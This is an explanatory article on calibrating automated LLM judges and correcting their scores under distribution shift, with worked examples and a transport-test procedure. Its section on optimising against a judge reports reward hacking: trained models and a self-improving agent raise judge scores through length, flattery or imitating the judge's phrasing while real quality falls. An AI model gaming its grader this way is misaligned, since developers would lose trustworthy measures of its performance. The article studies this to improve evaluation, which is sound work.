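# Keeping automated judges calibrated across settings and over time

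## What it means to calibrate an automated judge

An automated judge is a language model that scores the output of another AI system. Its score may be a label such as "correct", a grade from 1 to 5, or a probability that the answer is good. The term also covers the model's prompt and settings, since changing either can change the scores. Developers use judges instead of human reviewers because judges are cheap enough to run on every answer. But a judge's errors tend to be in the same direction from case to case, so averaging more scores does not remove them. Calibrating a judge means measuring its errors on a small set of cases that people have labelled, then using those measurements to correct its scores on all other cases.

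Suppose a company runs a customer-service chatbot. Its evaluation team asks people to mark 500 of the chatbot's answers as acceptable or not, runs an automated judge on the same 500, and finds that people accept 70% of the answers the judge scores at 0.8. The team then treats a score of 0.8 as a 70% chance that people would accept the answer. Three months later, the company ships a new version that writes longer answers. The judge and the customers' questions haven't changed, but this judge gives long answers higher scores whether or not they help. People would accept only 55% of the new answers that score 0.8. Because the team still treats that score as a 70% chance, it reports an improvement that didn't happen.

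The chatbot, with its prompt and settings, is the *system under test*, which some papers call the policy. The human verdict, trusted but expensive, is the *reference label*, or oracle label. The *calibration map* is the function, fitted on labelled examples, that turns a judge score into an expected reference label. Here it turns 0.8 into 0.7. The *residual* is the reference label minus the map's prediction, so an acceptable answer with a score of 0.8 has a residual of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 and an unacceptable one has a residual of −0.7. At that score, the residuals average zero for the old chatbot's answers and −0.15 for the new chatbot's. A calibration map *transports* to a new setting if it remains accurate there without refitting, so this map did not transport to the new chatbot.

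Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, put the point as an identity. With $S$ for the judge score, $Y$ for the reference label and $f$ for the map, and with every average taken over the new system's outputs,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y] - \mathbb{E}[f(S)] = \mathbb{E}[Y - f(S)].$$

The algebra is trivial but useful. The left side is the error in the figure the team reports, and the right side is the average residual, which the team can estimate from a small labelled sample from the new system (a *transport test*). Landesberg and Narayan also stress that a map can fail even when the prompts stay identical, because a new system answers in a different style and the judge's biases interact with that style.

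### Turning a score into a probability

A judge that reports probabilities is calibrated if they match the observed frequencies. In the standard example from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), 80 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) applies the same definition to judges and adds that a judge is calibrated only with respect to a particular distribution of cases.

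*Temperature scaling* is the simplest repair. It converts the score $s$ to log-odds, $\operatorname{logit}(s) = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, divides by one fitted number $T$, and converts back with the logistic function $\sigma$:

$$g_T(s) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(s)}{T}\right), \quad T > 0.$$

With $T = 2$, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75. A score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 for any $T$. Temperature scaling can therefore correct a judge whose scores are too extreme, but it does little for one that is too lenient.

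*Platt scaling*, the older method from which Guo and colleagues derived temperature scaling, adds an offset:

$$g_{a,b}(s) = \sigma(a \operatorname{logit}(s) + b).$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $b = -0.5$, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.65 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.38. Afrin and Shihab require $a \geq 0$, so that a higher score never maps to a lower probability. Both methods are usually fitted by choosing the numbers that minimise log loss on the labelled cases. Log loss is a penalty that grows steeply when the map gives a high probability to the wrong outcome.

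*Isotonic regression* fits the non-decreasing step function closest to the labels in squared error, instead of assuming a formula. Suppose a judge grades answers from 1 to 5, the team has 20 labelled answers at each grade, and people accept 20%, 50%, 40%, 70% and 90% of them. The rates for grades 2 and 3 are out of order, so the method pools the two grades and assigns 45% to both. The other grades keep their observed rates. Pooling preserves the mean, so the average acceptance rate over the labelled set stays at 54%.

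All three methods need absolute verdicts on individual outputs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that such verdicts are more subjective and harder to collect than preferences between two answers. It also notes that isotonic regression needs more of them than Platt scaling, because a step function can fit noise more easily. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compared the methods on the combined scores of several judges and found Platt scaling the most robust default. Isotonic regression memorised the labels when the combined scores took only a few distinct values.

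Isotonic regression is still used in practice. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) describes a jury of three language models that graded diagnoses more strictly than a panel of medical experts did. The researchers had 300 panel scores for diagnoses by language models and 30 for diagnoses made on the ward. They fitted a separate isotonic map for each jury member on each of four scales, including clinical reasoning and patient safety. The corrected scores matched the panel's on average, but the fitting method guarantees this, so the match is not evidence that the maps would hold elsewhere. The correction also narrowed the spread of scores, because it raised them all while the top grade stayed at 5.

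A calibration map can use other inputs besides the judge's score. Landesberg and Narayan fit a first-stage model that also uses the length of the response, then apply isotonic regression to its output. In their experiments, this improved the ranking of systems. It might also have fixed the chatbot team's problem, if response length was the only cause.

### Correcting a pass rate

Many judges return only "pass" or "fail", so there is no curve to fit. The rates that matter for such a judge are its *sensitivity*, the share of truly good outputs that it passes, and its *specificity*, the share of truly bad outputs that it fails.

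Take a judge with sensitivity 0.8 and specificity 0.7, and 200 answers of which people accept exactly half. The judge passes 80 of the 100 good answers and, wrongly, 30 of the 100 bad ones. That makes 110 passes, a judged pass rate of 0.55 against a true rate of 0.5. In general, if $\theta$ is the true pass rate and $p$ the judged one,

$$p = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \theta).$$

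Solving for $\theta$ gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*:

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{J}, \qquad J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1.$$

Here $J$ is 0.5, and the correction gives (0.55 + 0.7 − 1)/0.5 = 0.5, as it should. $J$, known as *Youden's J*, equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers at the same rate. When $J$ is 0, the verdicts carry no information and the formula divides by zero.

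For this judge the first equation reduces to $p = 0.3 + 0.5\,\theta$, so when a system's true pass rate rises by ten points, its raw pass rate rises by only five. Weak systems look better than they are and strong ones look worse. A true rate of 0.1 shows up as 0.35, and a true rate of 0.9 as 0.75. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the crossing point, which here is 0.6, the only true rate that this judge reports correctly. Under the equation, the judged rate must lie between 0.3 and 0.8. If the team observes 0.85, the corrected rate exceeds 1, which means either that a small sample gave an unlucky result or that the sensitivity and specificity do not apply to this setting.

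*Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023, skips the two error rates. It averages the judge's verdicts over many unlabelled outputs, then subtracts the judge's average error on a few labelled outputs from the same system. If the judge passes 55% of 1,000 unlabelled answers, and on the 200 labelled ones it passes 110 where people pass 100, its average error is 0.05 and the estimate is 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50. The method works for graded scores as well as for pass or fail. A later version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a tuning number $\lambda$, so that a weak judge counts for less:

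$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y}_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(\hat{p}_{\text{unlabelled}} - \hat{p}_{\text{labelled}}).$$

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, set out the variance of each estimator. Putting the worked example into their formulas, with 200 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled answers, gives these margins:

| Method | Estimate (truth 0.50) | 95% margin | Where the labels must come from |
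|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judged pass rate | 0.55 | ±0.03 | No labels |
| Human labels alone | 0.50 | ±0.07 | The system under test |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.50 | ±0.13 | Any system on which the judge has the same error rates |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.50 | ±0.08 | The system under test |
| PPI++ with the best λ (0.42) | 0.50 | ±0.06 | The system under test |

The raw rate has the narrowest margin of error, but its interval does not contain the true rate. Rogan–Gladen has the widest margin, because dividing by $J$ doubles every sampling error. Chen and colleagues prove that, when the labels come from the same population, prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples.

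With a judge this weak, a team that ignored the judge and reported only its 200 human labels (second row) would do better than with Rogan–Gladen and about as well as with any other method. Lee and colleagues work out when using a judge improves on the human labels alone. At a true pass rate of 0.5, and with unlimited judged outputs, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must get about 85% of each right before Rogan–Gladen gives a better estimate than the human labels used to calibrate it. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, met this condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

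Rogan–Gladen is attractive mainly because its measurements can be reused, which Fiedler (2026) contrasts with PPI++ in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Sensitivity and specificity describe the judge, so a team can measure them once and apply them to later chatbots without labelling more data, provided the judge errs at the same rates on all of them. PPI++ generally needs fresh labels for each system. Reusing the measurements is risky because the error rates may differ between chatbots, and a success on one population does not test whether they do. When Lee and colleagues corrected the win rates of six models on Chatbot Arena, their 95% intervals contained the true rate 95 to 99% of the time, but they had drawn the labelled and unlabelled cases at random from the same data.

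### Ranking systems, stating a level, acting on one score

How much accuracy a calibration needs depends on what the team will do with it.

A judge's errors matter least when it is used to choose between two chatbots, because overrating both by the same amount doesn't change which one scores higher. But if the judge overrates one more than the other, as it did with the longer answers above, it can rank the worse chatbot higher.

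A *level claim* states how good a system is in absolute terms, for instance that customers would accept 90% of its answers. Errors don't cancel in a level claim, so the average residual has to be zero. Landesberg and Narayan tested level claims on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five systems. They built 95% confidence intervals from raw judge scores in 50 repeated runs, and none contained the true value. When they used calibrated estimates and also allowed for uncertainty in the calibration map, about 95% of the intervals contained it. The reference labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows that a cheap judge can predict an expensive one, but human labels may be harder to predict.

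Some teams use the score to decide what happens to a single answer, such as releasing it at 0.8 or above and otherwise sending it to a person. The map must be right at each score and for each kind of case, because errors that cancel out in an average can still lead to wrong decisions about individual answers. Suppose a map assigns 0.8 to a batch that is half code and half creative writing, and the true rates are 0.9 for code and 0.7 for writing. The average is right, but the release rule lets through three times as many bad pieces of writing as bad pieces of code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* warns that one reward score can mean different things for a coding question and a creative prompt. Calibration alone is also not enough for such a rule, because a judge that gives every answer the overall pass rate is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a team choose which answers to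 check.

Teams often defend a judge by showing that it ranks answers well, but good ranking does not show that its probabilities are calibrated. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Applying a strictly increasing map $g$ to the scores leaves AUROC unchanged, because $g(s_1) > g(s_2)$ exactly when $s_1 > s_2$. For example, a judge could halve every probability it reports and keep the same AUROC. Afrin and Shihab state that an unchanged ranking is compatible with both excellent and terrible calibration.

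The result covers only individual answers. A strictly increasing map can still change the order of *systems* by average score. Suppose a score of $s$ corresponds to a probability of $s^2$. System A receives 0.9 on half its answers and 0.1 on the rest, an average of 0.50, while System B receives 0.55 on every answer. B leads on the raw scores, but after correction A leads with an average of 0.41 to B's 0.30.

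### Earlier forms of the problem

The pass-rate problem arose first in medicine. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Rogan and Gladen showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and published a correction. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. A separate validation study put the test's sensitivity at 0.941 and its specificity at 0.969, and the correction cut the estimate to 2.4%. The standard error was 3.7 points, larger than the estimate, largely because the specificity was based on 32 people. Edwards and colleagues say the error rates must be "transportable to the main study", a condition that also applies to judge evaluation.

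Drug trials show that a measurement can predict an outcome and still mislead about a treatment's effect on it. A *surrogate endpoint* is a quick measurement, such as blood pressure, that stands in for a slow outcome, such as survival, much as a judge score stands in for a human verdict. In 1996, Fleming and DeMets summed up a run of failures in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* with the line "A correlate does not a surrogate make." Irregular heartbeats predict death after a heart attack, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress them, and more than 200,000 Americans a year took these drugs. When a trial counted deaths, 63 patients on two of the drugs had died, against 26 on placebo. The correlation was real among untreated patients, but the drugs also affected the body in ways that the heartbeat measurement missed. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming add in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be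 Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (2020) that a surrogate validated for one class of drug may fail for another class, or even for another drug in the same class. An evaluation team faces the same problem, because a judge validated on one chatbot version may fail on another.

Calibration can deteriorate when the inputs change, as research on image classifiers has shown. Guo and colleagues had found that temperature scaling works remarkably well, on the stated assumption that the labelled cases and the later ones come from the same distribution. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) calibrated classifiers on clean images and tested them on images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities. Temperature scaling kept the gap between confidence and accuracy small under mild distortion, but the gap grew significantly as the distortion increased.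 The scaled classifiers still did better than uncorrected ones. These tests changed only the inputs, not the standard for a correct answer, since a blurred photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog.

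## Which kinds of change break which corrections

Any correction that reuses old labels requires something to have stayed the same since people made them. A calibration map requires each score to keep its meaning, the Rogan–Gladen correction requires constant sensitivity and specificity, and prediction-powered inference with labels from an older system requires a constant average error. A change can preserve one of these conditions and violate the others, so a team has to know what changed before choosing a correction.

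### Three kinds of shift

*Covariate shift* means that the mix of cases changes while the chance that a given case is correct stays the same. Suppose people accept 90% of a shop chatbot's answers about deliveries and 50% of its answers about refunds. In November, half the questions are about refunds, so people would accept 70% of the answers overall. In January, when customers return Christmas presents, 80% of the questions are about refunds and the overall rate falls to 58%, even though the chatbot is no worse at either kind of question.

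*Label shift* means that the share of correct cases changes while the judge's error rates on correct and incorrect cases stay the same. For example, more of the people who take a flu test in winter have flu, but the test still detects the same share of infected people and clears the same share of healthy ones. However, the chance that someone who tests positive has flu rises. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.7, that chance is 23% when one in ten of the people tested is infected and 73% when half are.

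*Conditional shift* is a change in the probability that an answer with a given judge score is correct. School grades shift in this way when teachers start marking more leniently, because you can then infer less about a pupil from an A. With an automated judge, the cause may be a change in how people review answers. If a company tells its reviewers to reject any answer that lacks a link to the returns policy, they will accept fewer answers at every score, even though the answers and scores have not changed.

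These categories overlap, since label shift also changes what a score means. But under label shift, a team that knows the judge's error rates can calculate the new meaning, as in the flu example. If the human standard changes, the team can't tell from the old data by how much.

### Same questions, different answers

The chatbot's shift toward longer answers could by itself explain why acceptance at a score of 0.8 fell from 70% to 55%. Suppose that, at this score, people accept 75% of short answers and 50% of long ones from either version. If 80% of the old version's answers at this score were short, its acceptance rate was 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.70. If only 20% of the new version's are short, its rate is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.55.

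Researchers disagree about what to call a change in response style. Chen and colleagues list it as an example of covariate shift, which makes sense if a "case" is a question together with its answer, because people judge any given answer as they did before and only the mix of answers has changed. Landesberg and Narayan reserve "distribution shift" for a change in the prompts and call this a transport failure. That also makes sense, because a map that uses only the score makes the same prediction for long and short answers with the same score.

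Adding response length to the map is enough here, but the map will still be wrong if the new version also flatters customers and the judge gives flattering responses higher scores. A team can add the features it suspects, but it can't know from the scores alone whether it has found them all.

### One judged pass rate, two true rates

The earlier judge has sensitivity 0.8 and specificity 0.7. When the true pass rate was 0.5, people accepted 80 of the 110 answers that it passed (73%) and 20 of the 90 that it failed (22%). The company then releases a new version of its chatbot, and the judged pass rate rises from 0.55 to 0.70. Nobody has labelled any of the new answers.

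If each verdict means what it meant before, people would still accept 73% of the passes and 22% of the fails, so the true pass rate is

$$0.70 \times \tfrac{80}{110} + 0.30 \times \tfrac{20}{90} = 0.576.$$

If sensitivity and specificity are what they were before, the Rogan–Gladen correction applies, and the true pass rate is

$$\frac{0.70 + 0.7 - 1}{0.5} = 0.80.$$

So the new version is either 8 or 30 points better than the old one. The table shows what each assumption implies for 1,000 new answers.

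| | Verdicts mean the same as before | Sensitivity and specificity are the same as before |
|---|---|---|
| Passed and acceptable | 509 | 640 |
| Passed but unacceptable | 191 | 60 |
| Failed but acceptable | 67 | 160 |
| Failed and unacceptable | 233 | 140 |
| True pass rate | 0.576 | 0.80 |
| Sensitivity | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.55 | 0.70 |

Both columns contain 700 passes and 300 fails, and the unlabelled data contain only these totals. Running the judge on another 100,000 answers would measure the 0.70 more precisely but would not help decide between the columns. Prediction-powered inference with the old labels subtracts the old average error of 0.05 and gives a third figure, 0.65.

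A few new labels would help far more, especially on answers that the judge rejected. People would accept 22% of those answers under one assumption and 53% under the other, so a sample of 30 would contain about 7 acceptable answers in the first case and about 16 in the second.

Without new labels, the team has to reason about the cause. The 0.80 is right if the chatbot now answers more questions correctly and the judge still passes good and bad answers at the same rates as before. The 0.576 is right if the chatbot is the same but customers ask more of the questions whose answers this judge tends to pass, and if, once the verdict is known, the kind of question gives no further information about the quality of the answer.

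Lee and colleagues argue for the assumption behind the 0.80. They assume that the probability of each verdict, given the true label, is the same in the labelled data and in the new data:

$$\Pr_{\text{new}}(\text{verdict} \mid \text{label}) = \Pr_{\text{old}}(\text{verdict} \mid \text{label}).$$

Their reason is that teams normally use the same judge and prompt on the labelled data and the test data. They do expect the true pass rate to change, because a team collects its expensive human labels once and then evaluates many batches of new answers. In a simulation, they fixed the true rate in the test data at 0.5 and varied the rate in the labelled data from 0.25 to 0.75. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased, but prediction-powered inference and a map from verdicts to labels were biased whenever the two rates differed.

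The simulated judge had constant error rates by construction. In practice, the same judge's error rates can change when the answers do, because sensitivity is an average over all good answers and specificity is an average over all bad ones. For example, a better chatbot may have stopped making obvious mistakes but still make subtle ones. The judge would then miss a larger share of the bad answers, and its specificity would fall. Fiedler found judges whose error rates differed markedly between two models. Lee and colleagues discuss a weaker condition, in which the verdict may also depend on features such as length or style, and error rates must stay constant only among answers that share those features.

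### A precise map or a robust correction

Landesberg and Narayan tested the two approaches on 9,999 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. People preferred the first answer, A, in about 51% of the test pairs. The researchers varied that share in the labelled set and kept the test set fixed. The Rogan–Gladen estimate barely changed, with an average absolute bias below 0.007. A continuous map uses the judge's score instead of a yes-or-no verdict, and its bias grew in proportion to the mismatch. The bias was −0.14 when A won 30% of the labelled pairs and +0.14 when A won 70%.

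In the worked example, label shift moved the true value from 0.50 to 0.80, but the map's estimate rose only to 0.576, a quarter of the distance. Because the judge makes many mistakes, a high score is weak evidence, so the map's predictions stay close to the average of the old labels. The Arena results follow the same pattern. The rate was 30% in the labelled set and 51% in the test set, and the map's estimate was about 37%, a third of the way between them.

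With matching shares, the continuous map was much more precise. Its root mean squared error was 0.009, against 0.032 for Rogan–Gladen. In a separate comparison on the same data, with three target systems that gave verbose, terse and contrarian answers, the errors were 0.004 and 0.061. The 95% intervals were ±0.015 and ±0.136, and both methods' intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time. Landesberg and Narayan tried five thresholds for turning scores into verdicts and reported Rogan–Gladen's results with the best one. They attribute the remaining gap to the division by Youden's J, which averaged about 0.41, and to the information lost when a score becomes a yes or a no.

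The map's bias grew by about 0.7 points for each point of mismatch, so a team can estimate how much mismatch it can tolerate. A mismatch of four or five points would produce an error of about 0.03, as large as Rogan–Gladen's. Few teams know the true pass rate of a new system to within five points before they evaluate it. But the experiment favoured Rogan–Gladen in one respect. Changing the share of A-wins in the labelled set does not change how the judge treats each kind of pair, so the method's assumption held by design.

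The following table sets out when a correction with old labels stays accurate.

| What changes | Calibration map | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered inference with old labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of cases | Accurate if a score means the same for every kind of case | Accurate if the error rates are the same for every kind of case | Accurate if the average error is the same for every kind of case |
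| The share of good answers, with constant error rates | Biased towards the old pass rate | Accurate | Biased |
| The human standard, with the same answers and scores | Biased | Biased | Biased |

Prediction-powered inference with fresh labels from the new setting handles all three rows.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can, in general, find the right correction from the unlabelled data. They measure calibration error as the average distance between the probability a map outputs and the actual frequency of correct answers.

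Their proof imagines two possible worlds. In both, the team has the same old labelled data, and every new case looks identical and gets the same score. In world A, a new answer has a 1/4 chance of being correct, and in world B it has a 3/4 chance. Any method receives the same data in both worlds, so it must report the same probability $q$ in both. Its calibration errors are $|q - \tfrac14|$ in world A and $|q - \tfrac34|$ in world B. These two distances add up to at least 1/2, so the larger is at least 1/4:

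$$\max\left(\left|q - \tfrac14\right|, \left|q - \tfrac34\right|\right) \geq \tfrac14.$$

Reporting 1/2 achieves this minimum, with an error of exactly 1/4 in either world. The same argument raises the bound to 1/2 if every new answer is wrong in one world and right in the other. The chatbot example above is a milder case of the same problem, because any single estimate must miss either 0.576 or 0.80 by at least 0.11.

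A team that wants to act on individual scores needs to know more than the new system's true pass rate. Suppose a judge gives half the old system's answers a score of 0.25 and the other half 0.75, and both scores are accurate probabilities that people will accept the answer. Two new systems get the same mix of scores. The scores are still accurate for the first, but for the second, people accept 75% of the answers scored at 0.25 and 25% of those scored at 0.75. Both new systems have a true pass rate of 0.5, like the old one, and the average score is also 0.5, so a claim about the overall pass rate would be correct for both. But Afrin and Shihab calculate a calibration error of 0 for the first system and 0.5 for the second. If the team released only answers scored at 0.75, people would accept 75% of them from the first system and 25% from the second.

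The impossibility result holds only if anything might have changed, and research on causal inference has studied what explicit assumptions make possible. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) define *transportability* as a licence to apply causal effects found in an experiment to a new population that researchers can only observe. Researchers diagram what causes what and mark where the two populations may differ. A set of rules then shows whether the data determine the answer and, if so, how to combine the data from both populations. Pearl and Bareinboim call a quantity identifiable if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same data also give it the same value. Worlds A and B fail this requirement. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", listing what might go wrong without stating what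 must be true for the result to carry over. An evaluation report makes the same mistake if it gives 0.80 without saying that the figure assumes constant error rates.

### Reweighting old labels

When only the mix of cases has changed, a team can reuse its old labels by giving more weight to the kinds of case that have become common. This is *importance weighting*. Let $x$ be a complete case, meaning the question and the answer, let $s(x)$ be its judge score, and let $g$ be a calibration map. Let $\ell$ be any penalty for a wrong prediction, such as log loss. The average penalty in the new setting is

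$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\ell(g(S), Y)] = \sum_x P_{\text{new}}(x) \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, \ell(g(s(x)), y).$$

Multiplying and dividing by $P_{\text{old}}(x)$ turns this into an average over the old cases:

$$\sum_x P_{\text{old}}(x)\, w(x) \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, \ell(g(s(x)), y) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w(X)\, \ell(g(S), Y)], \qquad w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)}.$$

A map that minimises the weighted penalty on the old labels therefore also minimises the ordinary penalty in the new setting, provided three conditions hold. The chance that a given case is correct, $P(y \mid x)$, must be the same in both settings, or the old labels are the wrong ones to average. Every case that can occur in the new setting must have been possible in the old one, or the weight divides by zero. The judge must also be unchanged, so that it still gives each case the same score.

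The same weights recover a pass rate. In the shop example, refund questions went from 50% to 80% of the total and delivery questions from 50% to 20%, so their weights are 1.6 and 0.4. The weighted average of the November labels is 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.58, which is the correct pass rate for January.

Afrin and Shihab tested the theory on artificial shifts built from the real scores of 12 judges, measuring the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. For a covariate shift designed to mislead an unweighted Platt map, estimated weights cut the error from 0.324 to 0.256, as much as the true weights did. For a mild covariate shift, weighting made no difference because the unweighted map already fitted well enough. For a label shift, adjusting the map with the true ratio of correct to incorrect cases cut the error from 0.233 to 0.173, while using a ratio estimated from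 unlabelled scores cut it to 0.214. For a conditional shift that reversed the meaning of the scores, the error stayed at about 0.31 with every correction they tried.

Weighting did not help between real tasks, such as mathematics and summarisation, because the questions had too little in common. A simple classifier could almost always identify a question's task from its wording. The usual warning sign of extreme weights is a low *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted cases that would carry the same information. Here it was 23.9 out of 24, which gave no warning, because the researchers had capped the largest weights and so left all the weights nearly equal.

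Landesberg and Narayan had the same trouble when they tried to evaluate a new system by reweighting the logged answers of an old one. Each weight was the probability that the new system would write an answer, divided by the probability that the old one would. After they stabilised the weights, the effective sample size exceeded 80%, but the method ordered pairs of systems correctly only 47% of the time, no better than chance. Only 19 to 49% of the old system's output fell in a region of possible answers that contained 90% of a new system's. The probabilities were also unreliable. Even for a copy of the old system with a different random seed, the raw weights gave an effective sample size of 26% instead of nearly 100%.

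In one experiment, generating fresh answers from each system and scoring them with a calibrated judge ranked the systems correctly 94% of the time. Generating answers is cheap, so a team that has changed its chatbot has little reason to reweight the old chatbot's answers. The team still has to check whether the judge's calibration is accurate for the new answers.

### Optimising a system against its judge

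Developers also use judges to improve their systems, for instance by training a model to get higher scores. This is harder on a calibration than an ordinary product update, because the training favours whatever the judge overrates. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as a sum,

$$S = \text{true quality} + B + \text{noise},$$

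where $B$ is the judge's bias towards features such as length or flattery. If $B$ averages 0.1 before training, a correction can subtract 0.1. If training raises the average to 0.3, the same correction overrates the system by 0.2. A bias that stays constant does no such damage.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how a judge's verdicts lose their meaning during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and science questions. One of two judges checked each answer against a list of criteria for that question, and the model's reward depended on how many the answer met. Before training, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria. The other judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of both.

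Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the judge that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions. The questions and the judge were the same throughout, so the training caused a conditional shift. The model trained with the weak judge also became worse on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, so the panel had not merely turned stricter. Its score peaked at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

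The judge made the same kinds of mistakes from start to finish. It accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited claims that an answer never made, and accepted a related topic in place of the specific point. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. A team could therefore look for these mistakes before training begins, though it couldn't tell from the early answers how common they would become.

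Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubric Dropout* that a judge's score can rise while actual quality falls. They trained a model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger check. On medical questions, both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It then declined while the training judge's score climbed to 72%, and the gap widened from 29 to 44 points. A team that subtracted the early 29-point gap from the final score would have reported 43% for a model that the stronger judge scored at about 28%.

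Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias in either judge would move that judge's whole curve up or down, so it could not make one curve fall while the other rises. They concede that the stronger judge's errors might also have changed during training. But the model's answers had become more uniform and formulaic, which fits the explanation that it had learned shortcuts.

A team that tries 20 prompts and ships the one with the highest judge score is optimising against the judge, as training does, but on a smaller scale. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reviews evidence of exploitation through training, selection among several answers, and prompt changes. In one example, from Wahi's study of self-improving agents, exploiting the judge raised the pass rate on 47 contract-analysis cases from 68.1% to 100%. One trick was to imitate the judge's phrasing.

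A stronger judge reduces the problem, but it can't detect a fault that the criteria leave out. When Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B for training, strong judges that followed the criteria preferred the trained model to the original, while strong judges that assessed overall quality without the criteria preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. If a team's human reviewers work from the same criteria as its judge, their labels can have the same gap, and recalibrating the judge against those labels will not reveal it.

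## Testing a calibration map on a new model or prompt

Scores alone cannot show whether a calibration map still holds, so a team that changes its chatbot's model or prompt has to label some of the new answers. Landesberg and Narayan's proposed transport test uses those labels to check the average residual on the new system's output.

### The procedure

1. Keep the judge and the map fixed, and run the new system on the kind of prompts that the claim will cover.
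2. Draw a random sample of its answers, of a size chosen in advance, and ask people to label them under the same instructions as before.
3. Subtract the map's prediction from each label to get the residuals.
4. Use a one-sample t-test to check whether their true average could be zero.
5. When testing several systems, apply a stricter threshold to each.
6. Reuse the map for a system that passes. For a system that fails, refit the map with labels from that system or make no level claim about it.

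The test statistic is the average residual $\bar r$ divided by its standard error, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the residuals and $n$ the number of labels:

$$t = \frac{\bar r}{s/\sqrt{n}}.$$

Suppose the map predicts that people would accept 70% of the new chatbot's 5,000 answers. The team labels 100 of them at random. The map's predictions for those 100 also average 0.70, but people accept only 58, so the average residual is −0.12. If the standard deviation is 0.45, the standard error is 0.045 and $t$ is −2.67, which gives a p-value of 0.009. The 95% interval for the average residual runs from −0.21 to −0.03. The map fails the test on this chatbot, and the 70% estimate is probably 3 to 21 percentage points too high.

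If the map is accurate for four systems and each is tested at a 5% threshold, the chance that at least one fails by bad luck is 19%. The *Bonferroni correction* lowers that chance to 5% or less by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 1.25% here. The chatbot above would still fail at this stricter threshold.

The labelled answers must be a random sample, because the test estimates the average over whatever answers the team labels. If reviewers label only the answers that customers complained about, a good map will fail. Landesberg and Narayan (2026) warn in the documentation for their software package, *CJE*, that hand-picked cases and voluntary ratings can reverse a comparison. A team may deliberately label some kinds of answer at a higher rate, as long as it knows each answer's chance of selection and weights the residual by the inverse of that chance. *Transport-Safe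 Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) shows that a level corrected with these weighted residuals is unbiased even if the map is wrong.

The team should also fix the sample size before it starts, or it may be tempted to stop as soon as the result looks good. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 evaluations of up to 3,000 task attempts each and recomputed an ordinary 95% interval after every attempt. Only 53.5% of the evaluations had intervals that all contained the true success rate.

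### Why the average residual is the error in the level

The average residual, $\mathbb{E}[Y - f(S)]$, equals the error in the level, $\mathbb{E}[Y] - \mathbb{E}[f(S)]$, because the average of a difference is the difference of the averages. This holds for any judge, map or kind of shift, so testing whether the average residual is zero tests whether the level is right.

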